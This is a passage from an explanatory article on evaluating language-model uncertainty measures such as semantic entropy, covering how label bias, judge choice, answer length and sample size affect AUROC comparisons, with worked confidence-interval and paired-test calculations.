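Biased labels can change which uncertainty score has the higher AUROC. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. One score rates long answers as more uncertain than short ones. Another, based on agreement between samples, flags 80 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones, with half of each flagged group long. A text-overlap rule marks every long answer wrong and labels the short ones correctly, so it mislabels the 50 long answers that are right, out of 200 answers in total. The table compares this with flipping a quarter of the labels at random.

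| Score | True labels | A quarter flipped at random | Every long answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Answer length is useless as a score under the true labels, but it outperforms the agreement score under the biased labels because all 50 mislabelled answers are long. The length score flags all 50, and those flags count as correct under the biased labels, while the agreement score flags only 10 of them.

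Santilli and colleagues prove that label errors distort the AUROC whenever the errors depend on the uncertainty score, and show that this happens in practice. When they tested eight uncertainty measures on four models and four question sets, changing only the correctness rule changed how the measures ranked. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive under rules based on word overlap or on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but came last when judge models supplied the labels.

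Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words in an answer, like length, could affect both the score and the label, by raising a token-level score and lowering the overlap with the reference. They also warn against using the same model to judge the answers and to compute the uncertainty score. This matters for semantic entropy, which needs a model to group the answers. Suppose the samples split between "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", the graded answer is "Samuel Clemens", and the reference is "Mark Twain". If neither the clustering model nor the judge treats the names as the same man, the clustering model makes two clusters and the judge marks the answer wrong. Together, the two mistakes count as a success for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for clustering and GPT-4 for judging, and two models from the same developer may share some gaps in their knowledge.

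Janiak and colleagues measured how much detection scores change when a judge model replaces Rouge-L. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 3,600 to 4,200 questions from each of NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. These are the average AUROCs when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Model | Score | Rouge-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
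| Llama | Naive entropy, length-normalised | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Mistral | Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Mistral | Naive entropy, length-normalised | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |

The largest single fall was in perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The score fell by 31 per cent, losing about three quarters of its lead over chance. The paper reports a drop of 45.9 per cent because it divides the difference by the lower score.

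Semantic entropy was among the most stable measures, but its lead over naive entropy varied. The lead was 0.204 for Llama and 0.103 for Mistral with Rouge-L labels, and 0.143 and 0.079 with judge labels. When the prompt included five worked examples, which made the answers more like the references, the lead fell to 0.004 for Llama and −0.004 for Mistral with Rouge-L labels, and to 0.014 and 0.073 with judge labels. A paper could therefore report a gain of 0.20 or no gain for the same two methods, depending on the prompt and the labels.

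### Choosing the rule and averaging over judges

This freedom lets researchers make a method look better than it is, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how large this effect can be by choosing, for each of 14 measures, the correctness rule that made it look best. The table shows how often some of these measures ranked among the top three on the question-answering tests. The first column uses an average over several judge models as the reference.

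| Measure | Average over judges | Most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 13% | 33% |
| Greedy likelihood | 38% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Naive entropy, not normalised | 0% | 19% |

With the reference labels, length-normalised semantic entropy was in the top three more often than any other measure. But under a rule chosen to favour it, the greedy likelihood was there slightly more often than semantic entropy was under any rule. Answer length also did well enough under a favourable rule to look like a serious method.

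A judge model's labels still depend on which model, prompt and sampling temperature someone picks. A method's AUROC can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04 across single judges, which Ielanskyi and colleagues convert to a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.08. That is nearly as large as the gap of 0.099 in the 2024 results. The same labels apply to both methods in a comparison, so some of this variation moves their scores in the same direction, and the gap between them may vary less than each score. Even so, a lead of 0.02 under one judge is weak evidence that one method is better.

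They recommend computing the AUROC separately with each of several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little. All the judging in their experiments cost only about 40 dollars, because a judge writes just a word or two per answer.

Averaging AUROCs across judges makes the score less variable, but the average is still pulled towards 0.5 because each judge's AUROC is. Taking a majority vote on each label can reduce this pull. If three judges each err independently on a random tenth of the answers, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 per cent. The gap of 0.099 would then shrink to 0.093, rather than to 0.079 with a single judge. Neither averaging nor voting corrects a bias that all the judges share.

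Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested the measures on programming problems and constrained writing tasks, which need no judge because a program can test the code or check the constraints. In two further tests, they checked whether uncertainty rises when a question has no answer or when they shuffle words in the passage.

Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, combine the results. Each combination of a model and a question set is a game between two measures, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. After many games, a measure that leads another by 400 points has odds of about ten to one of winning the next. The ratings ignore the size of a win, so an AUROC lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1. No measure was best everywhere. The greedy likelihood did well on code, P(True) didn't stand out on any task, and length normalisation lowered performance in almost every setting except the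 shuffled passages.

All the measures did poorly on base models, where a random score had an unusually high rating. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration, by contrast, was best in base models. Judging credences by AUROC alone would therefore tend to favor models whose cluster shares are less trustworthy as probabilities.

### Answer length as a rival score

Answer length can predict errors even when a judge model supplies the labels. Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. They suggest that models add context to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. They also tried three scores that ignore the content of the answers. The table gives the average AUROCs over the same three question sets, with five worked examples in the prompt and labels from the judge model.

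| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Naive entropy, length-normalised | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the samples' lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC is only about 0.02 higher than that of the best length score on each model. On individual question sets, length sometimes ties or wins. For Llama on NQ-Open, semantic entropy and average length both scored 0.730, and for Mistral on SQuAD, average length scored 0.705 and semantic entropy 0.698. But a different length score was best for each model, so someone who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

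These results seem to conflict with those of Santilli and colleagues, whose length scores came last under judge labels. Santilli and colleagues used the same prompt as Farquhar and colleagues, which asks for one short sentence and leaves less room for length to vary. They also measured only the length of one answer. Janiak and colleagues note that their own models often ignored requests to be brief. These differences may explain the conflict, but nobody has tested this.

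A simple way to check for a length effect is to compare only answers of similar length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorted one model's responses into five groups by length. The hallucination rate was 0.27 in the shortest group and 0.85 in the longest. On those two groups alone, calling every long response uncertain would give an AUROC of 0.79, the same as the well-known average for semantic entropy. Within the groups, length had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. The uncertainty measures showed no recurring dependence on length in this test.

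*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) controls for answer length in its evaluation by matching right and wrong answers within narrow length ranges. After matching, length alone has an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53 for all eight combinations of model and question set, so a score that still does well must reflect something other than length.

The problem also affects newer models that write out their reasoning. *U-Space* (2026) reports that reasoning length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, only 0.01 below a score computed from five runs of the model. With length controlled, its AUROC fell to 0.524, while the paper's proposed uncertainty score lost only 0.018.

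*VLM-UQBench* (2026) compares answer length with semantic entropy on questions about images. The task was to detect questions with a problem in the image, rather than wrong answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, length had an AUROC of 0.78 and semantic entropy had 0.67. Length also had the higher AUROC for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 12B, by 0.12 and 0.10.

### What a length effect means for credences

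An answer's length is not a degree of belief, so if length ranks answers as well as semantic entropy does, the AUROC alone is no reason to think that semantic entropy measures a credence. The digit-counting rule showed the same thing for arithmetic.

Semantic entropy may still measure something besides length, since two scores with the same AUROC can order the questions quite differently. Janiak and colleagues report correlations between length and semantic entropy of 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral, so the two overlap but are far from identical. For Eigenscore, which measures how much the model's internal representations vary across samples, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.89. Eigenscore's average AUROC for Mistral also fell much further than semantic entropy's when the judge replaced Rouge-L, from 0.817 to 0.656.

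Longer answers can raise semantic entropy even when the model has no doubt about the answer. Suppose five samples read "Canberra, which became the site of the capital in 1908" and five read "Canberra, between Sydney and Melbourne". Neither sentence entails the other, so a strict clustering model would put them in two clusters, with an entropy of 0.69, although all ten samples give the same city. This will happen more often as answers get longer. If longer answers are also wrong more often, the extra entropy improves the AUROC but is unrelated to the model's confidence in its answer.

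On the other hand, a model may give longer answers because it is uncertain, much as people often talk around an answer they aren't sure of. The standard deviation of the lengths is also a crude measure of disagreement, since samples that repeat the same answer in the same words have the same length. Its AUROC of 0.751 for Llama may therefore come partly from the same variation between answers that semantic entropy measures.

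If the AUROC stays high after controlling for length, length can't explain the ranking. If the AUROC falls, the result is ambiguous, because the control may have removed a real sign of doubt along with the effect of verbosity. An experiment can separate doubt from verbosity better than a matched sample can. *U-Space* describes one that keeps the question and answer fixed and lengthens only the reasoning with irrelevant filler. Filler gives no evidence about the capital of Australia, so adding it should not change a measure of the model's credence in Canberra.

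### How many questions

An AUROC from a few hundred questions would come out differently with another few hundred. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, give several formulas for this uncertainty. A common one comes from the statisticians Hanley and McNeil. If $A$ is the AUROC, $W$ the number of wrong answers and $R$ the number of right ones, and no scores tie, the standard error is approximately

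$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(W-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(R-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{(W-1)(R-1)}}$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ estimates the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers both score higher than one randomly chosen right answer. $Q_2$ estimates the chance that one wrong answer scores higher than both of two right ones. They appear in the formula because the pairs in an AUROC aren't independent. One oddly scored answer affects every pair that contains it, so the 40,000 pairs made from 200 wrong and 200 right answers give far less information than 40,000 independent comparisons would.

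For an AUROC of 0.79 with 200 right and 200 wrong answers, $Q_1$ is 0.653, $Q_2$ is 0.697 and $A^2$ is 0.624. The numerator is 0.166 + 199 × 0.0288 + 199 × 0.0732, or 20.5. The standard error is the square root of 20.5 / 39,601, or about 0.023, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.745 to 0.835. Farquhar and colleagues tested 400 questions for each combination of model and question set, so a single result has roughly this much uncertainty if the model is right half the time.

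The smaller group of answers matters most. The table uses the same formula for an AUROC of 0.79.

| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.023 |
| 40 | 360 | 0.044 |
| 45 | 105 | 0.044 |
| 1,800 | 1,800 | 0.008 |

The first two rows both have 400 questions, but the standard error nearly doubles when the model gets only a tenth of them wrong. The third row has the same numbers of false and true claims as the biography test. Its real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 150 claims concern only 21 people, and claims about the same person are not independent. The last row has about as many questions as each question set in the study by Janiak and colleagues. With that many questions, the choice of judge can affect the score more than which questions were sampled, since the standard deviation from a single judge can be several times the row's standard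 error of 0.008.

The simple values of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume a particular shape for the score distribution. Discrete semantic entropy from ten samples takes only a few dozen values, and many answers tie at zero. Cho and colleagues also give a version that suits semantic entropy better because it estimates $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the actual scores and allows for ties.

### Comparing two methods on the same questions

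Two methods tested on the same questions share some of their luck. If a sample happens to contain many repeated errors, for example, semantic entropy and naive entropy will both do worse than usual. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* explains how this dependence changes the uncertainty of the difference. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, then

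$$SE_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2\rho\,SE_1SE_2}$$

Suppose two methods get AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.691, each on 200 right and 200 wrong answers, with standard errors of 0.023 and 0.026. If the methods were tested on separate sets of questions, the correlation $\rho$ between the two AUROCs is 0 and the standard error of their difference is 0.035. If they were tested on the same questions and $\rho$ is 0.6, that standard error is 0.022. The gap of 0.099 is large either way, at 2.8 or 4.5 standard errors. A gap of 0.05 would be about 2.3 standard errors with the same questions but only 1.4 with separate ones, which chance could easily produce.

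Papers seldom report $\rho$, and readers can't work it out from two AUROCs. Setting $\rho=0$ in the formula gives a cautious estimate, because a positive correlation makes the true standard error smaller. Checking whether the two methods' intervals overlap is even more cautious and can miss a real difference.

Researchers who have the score for each question can do better. DeLong's test estimates both standard errors and the correlation from the data. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that it divides the difference between the AUROCs by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The alternative is a paired bootstrap, which the statistics package *pROC* implements:

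1. Draw a new set of questions from the original one, with replacement, so that some questions appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the AUROC of both methods on this new set, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this many times (2,000 is the default in *pROC*) and use the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error.

When a bootstrap compares two methods, each draw must keep a question's two scores and its label together. Otherwise the bootstrap loses the correlation between the scores and treats the methods as if they had been tested on separate questions. Both methods should also use the same graded answers and, if possible, the same samples.

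Neither test accounts for mistakes in the labels. A biased labeling rule makes the same errors in every resample, and with enough questions it can make a spurious difference highly significant. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison with a different judge.

### Averages over question sets

The averages of 0.790 and 0.691 have no published standard errors. If the 30 results behind each average were independent, each with a standard error of 0.023, the standard error of the average would be 0.023/√30, or about 0.004. But they aren't independent, because the six models answered questions from the same five sets, and a set that suits semantic entropy will raise its score for all six models.

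An average also hides how much the gain varies between question sets. Gains of 0.10 on all five sets average 0.10, and so do gains of 0.26, 0.24, 0.02, 0 and −0.02. In the first case, a reader could expect a similar gain on a new set of questions, but in the second, the gain would depend on whether the new questions resembled those in the two sets with large gains.

Farquhar and colleagues reasonably prefer consistent results across question sets to standard errors, because a standard error describes how much a score might vary with other questions from the same set, not with a different kind of question. But with only five sets, one of two equally good methods would win on all of them about once in 16 times by chance. Winning in all 30 combinations of model and question set would be weaker evidence than it sounds, since the models share the questions.

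Readers can judge an average better if they also have the gain on each question set, with an interval from a paired test. To estimate the uncertainty of the average, researchers can resample whole question sets as well as questions, keeping the results for all six models together. With only five sets, the resulting interval would be wide and rough, but it would reflect how little researchers can learn from five sets about other kinds of question.
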